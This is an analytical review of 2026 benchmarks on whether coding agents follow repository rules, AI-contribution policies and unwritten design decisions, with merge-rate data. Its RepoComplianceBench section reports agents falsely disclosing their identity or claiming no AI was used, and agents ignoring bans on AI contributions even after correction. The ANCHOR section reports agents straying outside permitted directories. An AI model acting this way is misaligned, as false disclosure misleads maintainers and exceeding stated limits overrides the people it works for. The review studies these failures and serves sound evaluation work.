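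Of the 823 checkers, 529 (64%) only approximate their rule. For Django's past-tense rule, for example, the checker looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. When Dang and colleagues read the verbs in 3,661 commit subjects, they agreed with the checker on 99.6%. Other checkers are cruder. The machine-learning library scikit-learn requires contributors to list retired functions in its reference documentation, but the checker confirms only that the agent edited the list, so an entry with the wrong name would pass. Still, when Dang and colleagues counted only the 294 exact checkers, no model's compliance rate changed by more than 4.7 points, so the approximations don't explain the low scores.

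Outright mistakes in the checkers are a bigger concern. Two people with software engineering experience independently reviewed 150 checkers and, after weighting for project size, accepted 87.2% on average. If the sample is representative, about 105 of the 823 checkers are faulty. The most common fault is a precondition that is too broad, so some of the reported violations may involve rules that didn't apply. Dang and colleagues left the rejected checkers in the benchmark. This affects estimates of how often an agent breaks a rule more than comparisons between agents, which all face the same checkers. A team with a few dozen checkers can review them all.

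The compliance rate also gives every rule the same weight. In SymPy, a 72-character commit line lowers the rate as much as a missing regression test. A team can fix this in its own test by reporting compliance with the serious rules separately.

Dang and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 Luna as a frontier model, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents it as the fast, lowest-cost member of a family whose flagship is Sol. The set-up may also have lowered Luna's performance. Its resolve rate in their mini-SWE-agent run was 14.4 percentage points lower than in Vals AI's run, which used the same harness but connected to the model through a different interface.

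Stronger models probably follow more of the rules they are given, though far from all. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding exercises, each with 25–35 rules. The rules came from the user's request, project files and other places where an agent finds instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 followed the most, 85.9%, and the lowest score was 72.1%. These results are most comparable to SWE-CC's runs with a rules file, where scores ranged from 56.9% to 71.2%, but the tasks and rules differ, and a language model helped decide most of the verdicts.

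Huang and colleagues also tested how much of this compliance was coincidence. They ran tasks without a given rule to see what each model did by default, then separately scored the rules that went against those defaults. Every model scored lower on those rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. A team can do the same with its own checkers by first running the agent without the rules. If the agent already meets a rule in nearly every run, a high score on that rule later is little evidence that it reads instructions.

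### Projects' rules on AI contributions

The rules that agents broke most often in SWE-CC are also the newest. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, studied 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. Of the policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Permission usually has conditions. Close human involvement, such as reviewing and understanding the code, is required by 67.3% of the policies, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Yang and He (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, identified 12 governance strategies in 67 prominent projects, and a ban is only one of them.

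Projects' rules on AI vary so much that no default can satisfy them all. Apache Kafka, a data-streaming system, asks contributors to name their AI tool in a line at the end of the commit message. Requests, a Python library for web requests, tells them to remove any line that credits an AI as co-author. The programming language Zig bans AI-generated code and prose entirely. SciPy's *AI Policy* accepts AI-assisted code but forbids agents from submitting pull requests autonomously. The policies also change quickly. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy, 84 of them created in 2026, and maintainers had already revised half.

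*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents follow projects' rules on AI contributions. Its benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, has 106 issues from 49 repositories. Each issue tests one rule, which may ban AI contributions, require disclosure, require the contributor to run certain checks, or reserve a step for a human. The agents were DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. There were three conditions. In the first, the repository was left unchanged. In the second, the rule was quoted in a context file, AGENTS.md. In the third, an agent that had broken the rule got one message that named the rule and asked it to fix the submission.

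| Rule | Unaided | Rule quoted | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline or withdraw where AI work is banned | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the AI truthfully | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a reserved step to a human | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

Each range runs from the lowest agent's result to the highest. For disclosure and required checks, the last column includes runs that complied from the start. The results for reserved steps come from only 9 or 10 runs per agent.

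Agents again struggled first to find the rule. Excluding runs where a context file already contained it, they opened the relevant policy in 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5%). That rate is even lower than in SWE-CC, where the prompt pointed to the guidelines.

Quoting the rule helped three of the four agents with disclosure but had almost no effect on whether agents ran the required checks, which depended mainly on the agent. GPT-5.5 ran at least one required check in 92% of unaided runs, compared with 4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. After a correction, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks every time. The standard was lenient because a check counted even if it failed.

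Disclosures could be false as well as missing. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes credited their work to Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI was used. A checker that only looks for a disclosure would accept one that names the wrong model. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harness fill in the model's identity, which it already has.

Bans had the least effect. The abstract reports that agents never refused under any condition, which slightly overstates the results: GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs with the ban quoted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 after a correction. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions to add to their work but resist instructions to undo it, and that stronger models resist more. The table supports the first conclusion well. The second rests largely on GPT-5.5 withdrawing its work in none of 30 corrected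 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex doing so in 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the researchers' own calculation, no refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%, so a team that sees no violations in 30 runs of its own test can't rule out a violation rate that high.

People may also disagree about what an agent should do when its user asks for a fix to a project that bans AI contributions. No agent submitted anything to a real project in these runs, so a commit and a written pull request description counted as a submission. Under this scoring, an agent that prepared the fix and warned its user about the ban would still have violated the rule, although many users might consider preparing the fix and warning them the right response. Few agents could have given this warning unaided, because they rarely opened the policy. Anyone who plans to send an agent's work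 to another project therefore has to read that project's AI policy themselves.

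## Testing an agent against unwritten design decisions

An agent can follow every rule in a contribution guide and still make a change that the maintainers reject. Maintainers settle many design questions while reviewing a specific change, and the reasons stay in that discussion. Some conventions are never discussed and exist only as patterns in the code.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes a case from the project Phoenix in which an agent updated documentation about evaluating tables of data. The reviewer replied that the asynchronous version of the function, which was in a file the pull request didn't touch, was the more common choice. Farrag ran a program over 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The real share is probably higher, because the program misses many references and doesn't detect comments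 that describe a convention without naming a file or function. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high in a repository with ten times as many code files. Pull requests with no sign of AI use showed a similar pattern, so the pattern may have more to do with large codebases than with agents.

Researchers have tried three ways to recover these decisions and test agents against them. One extracts the decisions from old review threads and uses language models to judge each patch. Another turns review comments into executable tests. The third infers conventions from the code itself.

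### Ten years of one Django bug

A Django form can offer a list of related records, and a developer can restrict the list with a filter called `limit_choices_to`. Wesseling reported in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield* that the same record could appear several times when the filter involved a second table. The obvious remedy is `distinct()`, which asks the database to drop duplicate rows. Django's maintainers merged that fix, then removed it shortly before a release.

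The reason is in a different ticket, *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields*, where urandom reported that the new query failed on tables with a PostgreSQL `point` column, which stores a pair of coordinates. The database can't compare these values, so it can't identify duplicate rows. Another developer added that the same kind of query fails in Oracle on tables with long text fields.

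The bug then stayed open for nearly ten years. Contributors proposed removing the duplicates in Python or grouping the rows by the column that identifies each record. The eventual fix uses `Exists()`, which keeps a record if at least one matching row exists, so the duplicates never arise and the database doesn't have to compare whole rows.

Yu and colleagues gave this issue to Live-SWE-agent running Gemini 3 Pro. It added `distinct()` and passed all the benchmark's tests. They argue that the maintainers would have rejected the patch, which seems right, since the maintainers had already tried and reverted the same idea. The patch presumably passed because the tests had no column that the database couldn't compare. When a maintainer asked for a test that reproduced the old failure, Wesseling answered that it was hard to write because the problem was specific to PostgreSQL.

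`Exists()` has a drawback as well. Achtemichuk reported in *MySQL performance regression in forms.models.apply_limit_choices_to_to_formfield* that the new query took about 25 seconds on MySQL 5.7 with 3.4 million user records. A maintainer couldn't reproduce the delay on MySQL 8 and closed the ticket, and Achtemichuk went back to the older function locally. "Always use `Exists()`" would therefore be a poor rule to give an agent. A useful record of the decision also covers when each option is suitable.

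### SWE-Shield: decisions from review threads

SWE-Shield, the benchmark that Yu and colleagues published in April 2026, stores decisions in roughly that form. Each design constraint describes a problem and one or more options for solving it. Each option includes the reasons for it, the conditions under which it applies and example code.

A program called DesignHunter extracts the constraints. It splits a review thread into groups of six comments, and a language model lists the design suggestions in each group, ignoring procedural requests such as "please rebase". DesignHunter then compares the code before and after the discussion to check whether the contributor adopted each suggestion. It also keeps the rejected suggestions, which may describe alternatives or trade-offs.

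Next, DesignHunter groups suggestions that address similar problems. It groups them mostly by meaning, and partly by whether they come from the same thread or pull request. A model then merges each group into one constraint, or splits it if the problems turn out to be different. In the Django case, `distinct()` and `Exists()` could become two options for one problem, each with its own conditions.

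The process produced 10,885 constraints. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 374 and accepted 90.4% as valid. To build the benchmark, Yu and colleagues linked constraints to issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They linked a constraint to an issue if the constraint came from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue or was similar in meaning to the fix. Annotators checked all 2,458 links and kept 1,787, which cover 495 issues in six projects.

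Three language models then vote on each patch and constraint. The verdict is "satisfied", "violated" or, if the constraint doesn't apply to what the patch changed, "neutral". A patch satisfies the design only if at least one constraint applies and the patch meets every constraint that applies.

| Agent and model | Issues from | Passed the tests | Met every applicable constraint | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
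| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | Verified | 70.25% | 32.64% | 25.62% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 73.75% | 39.17% | 30.00% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 76.95% | 42.80% | 34.57% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pro | 13.44% | 41.50% | 4.74% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | Pro | 18.18% | 40.71% | 7.51% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | Pro | 30.43% | 39.13% | 13.83% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 42.69% | 50.20% | 22.53% |

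The paper reports pass rates of 70.25–75.95% on the Verified part, but the detailed counts support 76.95% for the best agent. Across both parts, design satisfaction ranges from 32.64% to 50.20%. The remaining cases include both violations and patches to which no constraint applied. On the Pro part, Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches satisfied the design in 50.20% of cases, violated it in 37.15%, and had no applicable constraint in 12.65%.

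One typical violation involves Django's file-locking function, `lock()`. The constraint is to catch only `BlockingIOError`, the error Python raises when an operation would have to wait, for example because another process holds the lock. The agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a much broader class, so the patch could hide unrelated failures.

Test results barely predict whether a patch satisfies the design. Yu and colleagues measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two results are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. For example, V would be 0.10 if half of all patches passed the tests and 55% of those satisfied the design, compared with 45% of the patches that failed. The highest value for any of the seven agents was 0.1157, which the paper shortens to 0.11, and none of the seven links was statistically significant at the 5% level.

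The paper says this calculation left out neutral results, but the published values of V match counts that group neutral patches with violations. The analysis therefore supports a slightly narrower claim, that passing the tests barely predicts whether a patch satisfies a recorded decision. Where design decisions are concerned, a passing test suite should hardly raise an estimate of *p*, the chance that a change meets every constraint.

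Models that fix more issues aren't much better at following design decisions. On the Pro part, where all four models ran in the same harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate was more than three times Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its design satisfaction was only 8.7 points higher.

Yu and colleagues also gave agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37.15% to 30.80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.92% to 35.27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it stayed above 30% for every model. In one case, the constraint required using the existing minimum and maximum functions first. The agent recognized that it should reuse them, but its revised patch still fell back on its own version in some situations. After revision, pass rates fell for every model except GPT-5, whose rate rose slightly.

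SWE-Shield can be unfair to agents because some constraints come from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue. That review took place after the point in the project's history where the agent starts work, so the agent can't look up what was decided. A team that builds its own version can avoid this by using only review threads that are older than the issue. Perfect compliance is also an unrealistic target, because Yu and colleagues found that some fixes that developers had accepted don't fully follow the relevant constraints. The benchmark leaves out simple style rules and any decision that reviewers never discussed.

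### SWE-Gate: a separate test for the constraint

The verdicts in SWE-Shield depend on language models, which agreed with human experts on 80.8% of a sample. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) uses executable tests instead. Its opening example comes from Pydantic, a Python library that checks and converts data. A contributor wanted to let users leave certain extra fields out of the output. The first version changed a public data format, and a reviewer pointed out that this would break existing code. At the reviewer's suggestion, the contributor added an optional parameter instead.

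Separate tests can check these two requirements. A functional test checks that the fields disappear from the output, and a compatibility test checks that code written for the old format still works. The contributor's first version would pass the functional test but fail the compatibility test.

SWE-Gate doesn't reuse the original tasks, because their solutions are public. A language model extracts a requirement from a real review, and an agent looks for a place in another project where the same requirement would make sense. The agent then inserts a bug there and writes the two tests and two different repairs. In one task, the code that exports a table to the format of the statistics program Stata silently accepts data types that the format doesn't support. The repair has to raise an error, and the constraint is that the message must name the unsupported type, which is easy to leave out when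 fixing the bug.

A task is valid only if the tests give these results:

| State of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original project | Passes | Not needed |
| Project with the inserted bug | Fails | Not needed |
| Bug repaired, constraint ignored | Passes | Fails |
| Bug repaired, constraint met | Passes | Passes |

The third row shows that the constraint is independent of the bug, since a repair can fix the bug and still violate the constraint. The fourth shows that a repair can fix the bug and respect the constraint, so an agent's failure can't be blamed on a constraint test that contradicts the functional test or requires something impossible. People inspected the tasks that passed these checks and an automated review. The final set has 303 tasks in 75 Python projects.

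He, Wang and colleagues tested four models in mini-SWE-agent. In the main experiment, they gave the agent the constraint in plain language along with the bug report, so violations can't be due to missing information.

| Model | Working repairs that broke the constraint | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67 of 227 | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67 of 187 | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72 of 202 | 35.6% |
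| GPT-4o-mini | 15 of 28 | 53.6% |
| Total | 221 of 644 | 34.3% |

Even the best model broke the stated constraint in nearly 30% of its working repairs. The overall rate of 34.3% may not be typical of agents, because it depends on which four models were tested. GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than the others and repaired only 28 bugs.

The second experiment withheld the constraint but kept everything else the same. Each cell shows the result without the constraint, then with it.

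| Model | Passed the functional tests | Met the constraint, among working repairs | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% → 74.9% | 54.6% → 70.5% | 41.3% → 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% → 61.7% | 50.7% → 64.2% | 36.3% → 39.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.0% → 66.7% | 54.2% → 64.4% | 38.0% → 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 9.2% | 20.8% → 46.4% | 3.3% → 4.3% |

Stating the constraint helped, but the middle column overstates the benefit because it counts only working repairs, and agents produced fewer of those when they knew the constraint. With the constraint stated, GPT-5.4-mini produced about 30 fewer working repairs out of 303 and only about 10 more that passed both tests. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement may steer an agent away from a simpler repair that works. Some of the loss could also be chance, since each task was run only once in each condition.

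GPT-5.5 gained the most. Its share of repairs that passed both tests rose by 11.5 points, with almost no loss of function. This is some evidence that stronger models make better use of a stated decision, though it comes from a single model.

The three stronger models did worst on constraints that require a fix to cover related cases, which they met in 46.3–63.0% of working repairs. They also had trouble releasing resources such as open files. They were better at distinguishing a missing value from an empty one (74.2–81.6%). The difficult constraints seem to be those an agent can't meet by changing only the place where the bug appeared. Some categories have few tasks, so the exact order is uncertain.

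SWE-Gate leaves out any requirement that its builders couldn't express as a test, including those on naming, documentation and formatting. Its tasks are artificial bugs in Python, each paired with a design decision from another project. The results therefore measure how well a model meets a plausible design requirement, not whether an agent could discover the requirement in the project's own history.

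### RepoNorm: conventions from the code

Conventions that nobody ever discussed can't be found in review threads. RepoNorm (He, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) looks for conventions in the code as well as in the documentation. It does this before anyone assigns a task, so the agent can reuse the results for many tasks in the same repository.

The main danger is inferring too much from a few similar functions. He, Zhang and colleagues use Jinja's filters, which transform values inside a page template, to illustrate how RepoNorm handles this. Some filters take a list and return a single result, and the example concerns what they should do when the list is empty.

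1. RepoNorm indexes the source code, and a language model describes what each part does. It notices that `first` and `random` both return Jinja's "undefined" value for an empty list. This value stands for a missing result, and users can configure how it behaves. The two filters detect the empty list in different ways, so the similarity isn't obvious from the text of the code.

2. A model proposes a rule: filters that reduce a sequence to a single value return the undefined value when the sequence is empty.

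3. RepoNorm lists every function in the file that contains the filters. It inspects all of them, or a sample if there are too many, and asks whether the rule covers each function and whether the function follows it.

4. The filters `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` follow the rule, but two others are counterexamples. For an empty list, `sum` returns its starting value, which is normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string. RepoNorm also notes that `min` and `max` share a helper function, so they don't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

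5. RepoNorm narrows the rule to filters that select one element from their input. This excludes `sum`, which adds the elements up, and `join`, which combines them. It then checks the new rule against the code again.

6. In a final check, RepoNorm can search the project's history. An earlier change had reorganized the ordinary and asynchronous versions of `first` and kept the same result for an empty list, which supports the rule. RepoNorm saves the rule under the path of the filters file, with its conditions and evidence, and labels it as an observed convention, which is weaker than a requirement.

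Without the counterexamples, an agent might have applied the first version of the rule to `sum` and broken every template that relies on getting zero.

The Jinja patch that lacked a changelog entry and the Tiktoken patch that lacked the text repair show different problems in finding a rule. The changelog requirement is in Jinja's contribution guide. RepoNorm has to identify it as an obligation that tests and documentation don't satisfy, and the changelog's "Unreleased" section shows where the entry goes.

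In the Tiktoken case, the hard part is deciding which code the rule should cover. The agent had already kept the repair on the old code path, so a rule about only that function would have changed nothing. To catch the omission, the rule has to cover any new code that passes text to the same encoder.

He, Zhang and colleagues tested RepoNorm on RepoNormBench, which has 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects and 160 reference norms that they compiled separately. The table shows the relative change in compliance compared with agents without extra guidance.

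| Model | All norms | Contribution norms | Behavioural norms | Norms the task didn't state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +10.77% | +45.44% | −0.44% | +17.69% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +7.42% | +34.94% | −1.03% | +11.34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +10.03% | +31.64% | +3.05% | +14.59% |

DeepSeek's compliance with contribution norms, which cover things such as tests, documentation and changelogs, rose from 33.82% to 49.19%. This 45.44% relative gain can sound more impressive than the result, because DeepSeek still missed about half of the norms.

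For behavioural norms, which include conventions like Tiktoken's text repair, the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The models already met most of these norms without help, so they had little room to improve. RepoNorm's benefit therefore came mostly from reminding agents about contribution work. The experiment doesn't show how much the inferred conventions contributed, because it didn't test them separately from the rules found in documents.

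Agents met nearly all behavioural norms in RepoNormBench, but more than a third of their patches violated a design constraint in SWE-Shield. The results differ partly because RepoNormBench gives credit for each norm met, while SWE-Shield fails a patch for a single violation and has an average of 3.6 constraints per issue. RepoNormBench's behavioural norms are also closely tied to whether the code works, so an agent often meets them just by doing the task properly.

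With RepoNorm, the share of tasks on which agents passed the functional tests rose by 5.79–9.09 percentage points, but the gains were not statistically significant. DeepSeek's result came closest, with a p-value of 0.052, which rose to 0.575 after correction for multiple comparisons. The number of tasks on which agents passed the functional tests and met every applicable norm rose from four to ten for DeepSeek, three to six for Qwen and one to two for Gemini. These gains weren't significant after correction either.

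General documentation was a poor substitute for explicit rules. He, Zhang and colleagues also gave agents codebase descriptions generated by a tool called CodeWiki. These raised the share of tasks that DeepSeek and Gemini solved by about seven percentage points, but overall compliance changed by less than 3% for every model. Agents apparently don't learn what maintainers expect with each change by reading how the project works.

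Of 300 entries sampled from RepoNorm's rules, 258 (86%) were correct in every detail. A language model made these judgments, and two human reviewers mostly agreed with it on a smaller sample. The rules for one version of a project have about 142 entries on average, so roughly 20 would contain some error. The rules fully covered only 21.88% of the reference norms, or 39.38% including partial matches.

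A less cautious version, in which another model reviewed the uncertain candidates, raised full coverage to 52.50% but lowered precision to 75.17%. The better version depends on who will read the rules. A maintainer can delete wrong entries from a long draft, but an agent may follow them.

Generating a set of rules took about nine minutes. Agents given the rules used about 34% more tokens (the units of text that models process) while coding than agents without guidance. The rules can also go out of date as the code changes.

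### Choosing between a judge and a test

Anyone can rerun an executable test and get the same result, but not every review comment can become a test. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) started with 1,313 human review comments, of which a language model classified 595 as specific and verifiable. They obtained working tests for 481. After dropping those where a coding agent couldn't fix the problem even when given the reviewer's comment, they had 234, or 18% of the original comments. Many of the discarded comments were questions or praise, so the share of real requirements that can be tested is probably higher.

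In one of their examples, a language-model judge was too lenient. A developer at PostHog, an analytics company, had added a database field that limited each entry to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit. An AI reviewer flagged the same problem but suggested a higher limit or a note in the documentation. The judge classed the two comments as raising the same concern, but the AI reviewer's suggestion failed the test, which checked the source code for `TextField`.

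The same test would fail a patch that removed the limit in some other way, even though that patch might satisfy the reviewer. This is a common weakness in the benchmark, since 82.1% of its tests inspect the source code's text or structure without checking what the program does. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the tests and found that some covered only part of the reviewer's comment or were tied too closely to one solution.

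A judge is more useful when many different patches could respect the same decision. Yu and colleagues argue that they need a judge because design constraints can't be executed. Their Django example doesn't fully support this, because `distinct()` causes a database error that a test could detect, although setting up a test with the right kind of column was difficult. Decisions about how to organize code or which helper to reuse may not affect behaviour, and then the options are a source check or a judge.

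A team can choose how to check each design decision separately. If breaking the decision causes an observable failure, a test is worth writing. If only one form is acceptable, a check of the source code is enough. For other decisions, a judge needs to know the preferred option, the reasons for it, and the conditions under which it applies. Otherwise, the judge may penalize a patch to which the decision doesn't apply.

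SWE-Gate's four-row table is a good model for testing any of these checks before using it on an agent. The team needs two patches that solve the problem, one that respects the design decision and one that violates it. If a judge can't tell them apart, its verdict on the agent's patch isn't very reliable.

He, Zhang and colleagues also tested RepoNormBench's checks, using 455 patches written for the purpose. The checks accepted all the compliant patches and caught 302 of 341 deliberate violations. The 39 they missed all involved misleading documentation, because the documentation check only confirmed that the agent had changed the text. A person or a language model would have to compare the text with the code to catch those.

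## Choosing the task and stating its limits

A team that has tested an agent still has to choose which work to give it and how to word the request. Data from public repositories help with choosing the work, and benchmarks with explicit limits help with the wording.

### Which pull requests get merged

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 from repositories with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks). The subset dates from December 2024 to July 2025, when agents were weaker and less common. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started over 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

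*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) found a merge rate of 71.5% in the subset. The rate was highest for documentation (84%), automated checks (79%) and build settings (74%), and lowest for bug fixes (64%) and performance improvements (55%). *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) included only closed pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on. It found a similar order, with 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features, 66.0% for bug fixes and 55.4% for performance. Documentation changes may be easier to get right, but reviewers may also examine them less strictly.

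Pinna and colleagues conclude that the type of task usually matters more than the agent. Bug fixes are an exception, with merge rates of 83.0% for Codex and 45.6% for Devin. That gap is wider than the one between the best and worst types of task.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) extended the data to November 2025 for 489 Python repositories. Narrow, well-defined tasks again tended to have higher merge rates than tasks that need a lot of context. The differences shrank in the last quarter of each repository's period of agent use.

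Larger changes were merged less often, but the link was weak. If you pick one merged and one unmerged pull request at random from Ehsani and colleagues' data, the unmerged one changes more lines about 58% of the time. Failed automated checks were a stronger warning sign, and each additional failure was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

A large change can still be merged quickly. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese and colleagues (2026) found that agent-supported pull requests in 391 Java repositories changed a median of 93 lines, compared with 52 for human ones, but their median time to merge was 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7. The median repository had three stars, so many of these developers were probably merging into their own projects.

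### What a merge rate leaves out

Comparisons between agents depend heavily on which pull requests a study includes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) also used AIDev, but took closed pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars and dropped those that only bots had reviewed. The table compares merge rates from the three studies.

| Agent | Ehsani and colleagues: all, including open | Peralta and colleagues: closed, popular repositories | Pinna and colleagues: closed, with outside review or comment |
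|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 71.0% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 71.4% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 58.7% | 68.0% |

Copilot's rate ranges from 43.0% to 68.0%, and Codex's large lead over Cursor disappears in the middle column.

Whether a change is accepted also depends on the repository. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared agent and human pull requests in the same 280 repositories. Rejection varied 2.4 times as much between repositories for agents as for humans. An agent can therefore look good because its users work in repositories that readily accept agents' changes.

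Many merges also involved little review. In the AIDev subset, 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by their submitter, compared with 57.6% of human ones. Review has probably become more common since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which uses a different sample of repositories, reports that the share of agent merges without review fell from over 50% early in the study period to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the human rate.

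Rejections are also hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests and found that the agent had clearly failed in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Duplicates made up 142 of the 600 rejections that Ehsani and colleagues sampled, so it's worth checking whether anyone else is already working on an issue before assigning it to an agent.

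Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. Reviewers asked for revisions or added their own commits in 15.4% of them, commonly to add missing tests, fix the automated checks or apply the repository's conventions, and less often to correct the core function. A merge therefore doesn't show that the agent met the project's constraints unaided.

A pull request's chances of being merged can also depend on who sends it, so it is useful to compare pull requests from the same author. Farrag cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which pull requests generated with Claude Code had a lower merge rate than human-written ones from the same authors and projects. Some maintainers have also become suspicious of anything that looks AI-generated. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examines pull requests that maintainers had flagged as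 low-quality AI output, the number of which peaked in May 2026. Maintainers usually gave no reason, and some cited only a feeling that the work looked like AI.

The field data support starting an agent on documentation, build settings and narrow fixes. They are much less useful for estimating how likely a change is to meet every constraint, or for choosing between agents.

### Tasks with explicit limits

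Merge rates don't show what the developer asked for. ANCHOR, the October 2026 benchmark from Zhu and colleagues, includes explicit limits in every request. Its 358 tasks come from 23 repositories and are all based on real GitHub issues. A language model read each issue, the accepted fix and a project summary, then wrote constraints that a senior engineer might set. The benchmark has 2,836 constraints, plus 600 items that test how constraints relate to each other.

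| Relation | The agent passes if it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Meets both constraints | Preserve the HTTP interface and add a regression test |
| Then | Meets both, in the stated order | Reproduce the bug, then fix it |
| Priority | Meets the more important constraint, even at the other's expense | Preserve the public interface, even if the diff exceeds 50 lines |

Simple rules check things like which files the agent changed. A language model judges the rest, and its judgments match people's least often on order and priority.

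Zhu and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and harness. The table shows the best one and four models that ran in both harnesses.

| Model | Harness | Solved the task | Single constraints met | Relations met | Tasks with every item met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cline | 43.6% | 70.1% | 63.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Cline | 36.9% | 64.3% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenCode | 36.3% | 67.4% | 62.6% | 11.5% |
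| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cline | 37.7% | 64.1% | 57.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenCode | 37.4% | 68.9% | 63.4% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Cline | 22.3% | 32.4% | 23.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | OpenCode | 30.6% | 60.1% | 51.1% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Cline | 23.5% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | OpenCode | 23.2% | 40.7% | 28.3% | 1.7% |

Neither OpenCode nor Cline is the better harness for every model. GPT-5.3-Codex solved almost the same share of tasks in both, but the share of constraints it met was 4.8 points higher in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V3.2 did 10.5 points better in Cline, while GPT-5.4-Mini met barely half as many constraints there as in OpenCode. These results come from single runs without significance tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

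Compliance also depends on what a constraint requires. The next table averages results for the seven models in the main comparison, each tested in both harnesses.

| Category | Constraints | Example | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 231 | Include command output as evidence | 41.0% |
| Workflow | 512 | Reproduce the bug before attempting a fix | 50.1% |
| Tool use | 371 | Run the tests with a 30-second timeout | 55.7% |
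| Testing | 530 | Add a test that reproduces the bug | 56.6% |
| Environment | 70 | Write no files outside the repository | 63.2% |
| Implementation | 283 | Catch specific exceptions | 63.9% |
| Code style | 223 | Extract duplicated logic into a shared function | 65.7% |
| Scope | 518 | Change files in one directory only | 66.6% |
| Security | 49 | Do not use `rm -rf` | 68.7% |
| Dependencies | 49 | Add no third-party dependency | 72.4% |

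The categories with the highest compliance contain many prohibitions, which a cautious agent can often respect without extra work. Constraints on reporting, workflow and testing do require extra work, often at a particular moment. Agents met the "then" relations only 46.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% for "both" and 64.0% for "priority", though some of that difference may come from the judge's errors. Even for scope, agents broke about a third of the constraints, so naming a permitted directory in the request doesn't reliably keep an agent inside it. The figures for security and dependencies are uncertain because those categories contain so few constraints.

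Adding the constraints had little effect on whether agents solved the task. In the main comparison, the share of solved tasks rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points, with individual changes between −4.1 and +4.5. Claude Opus 4.8's share fell from 45.3% to 43.6%. Following constraints may still make tasks harder to solve, since an agent can ignore a constraint and still fix the bug. In SWE-Gate, agents produced fewer working repairs when they knew the constraint.

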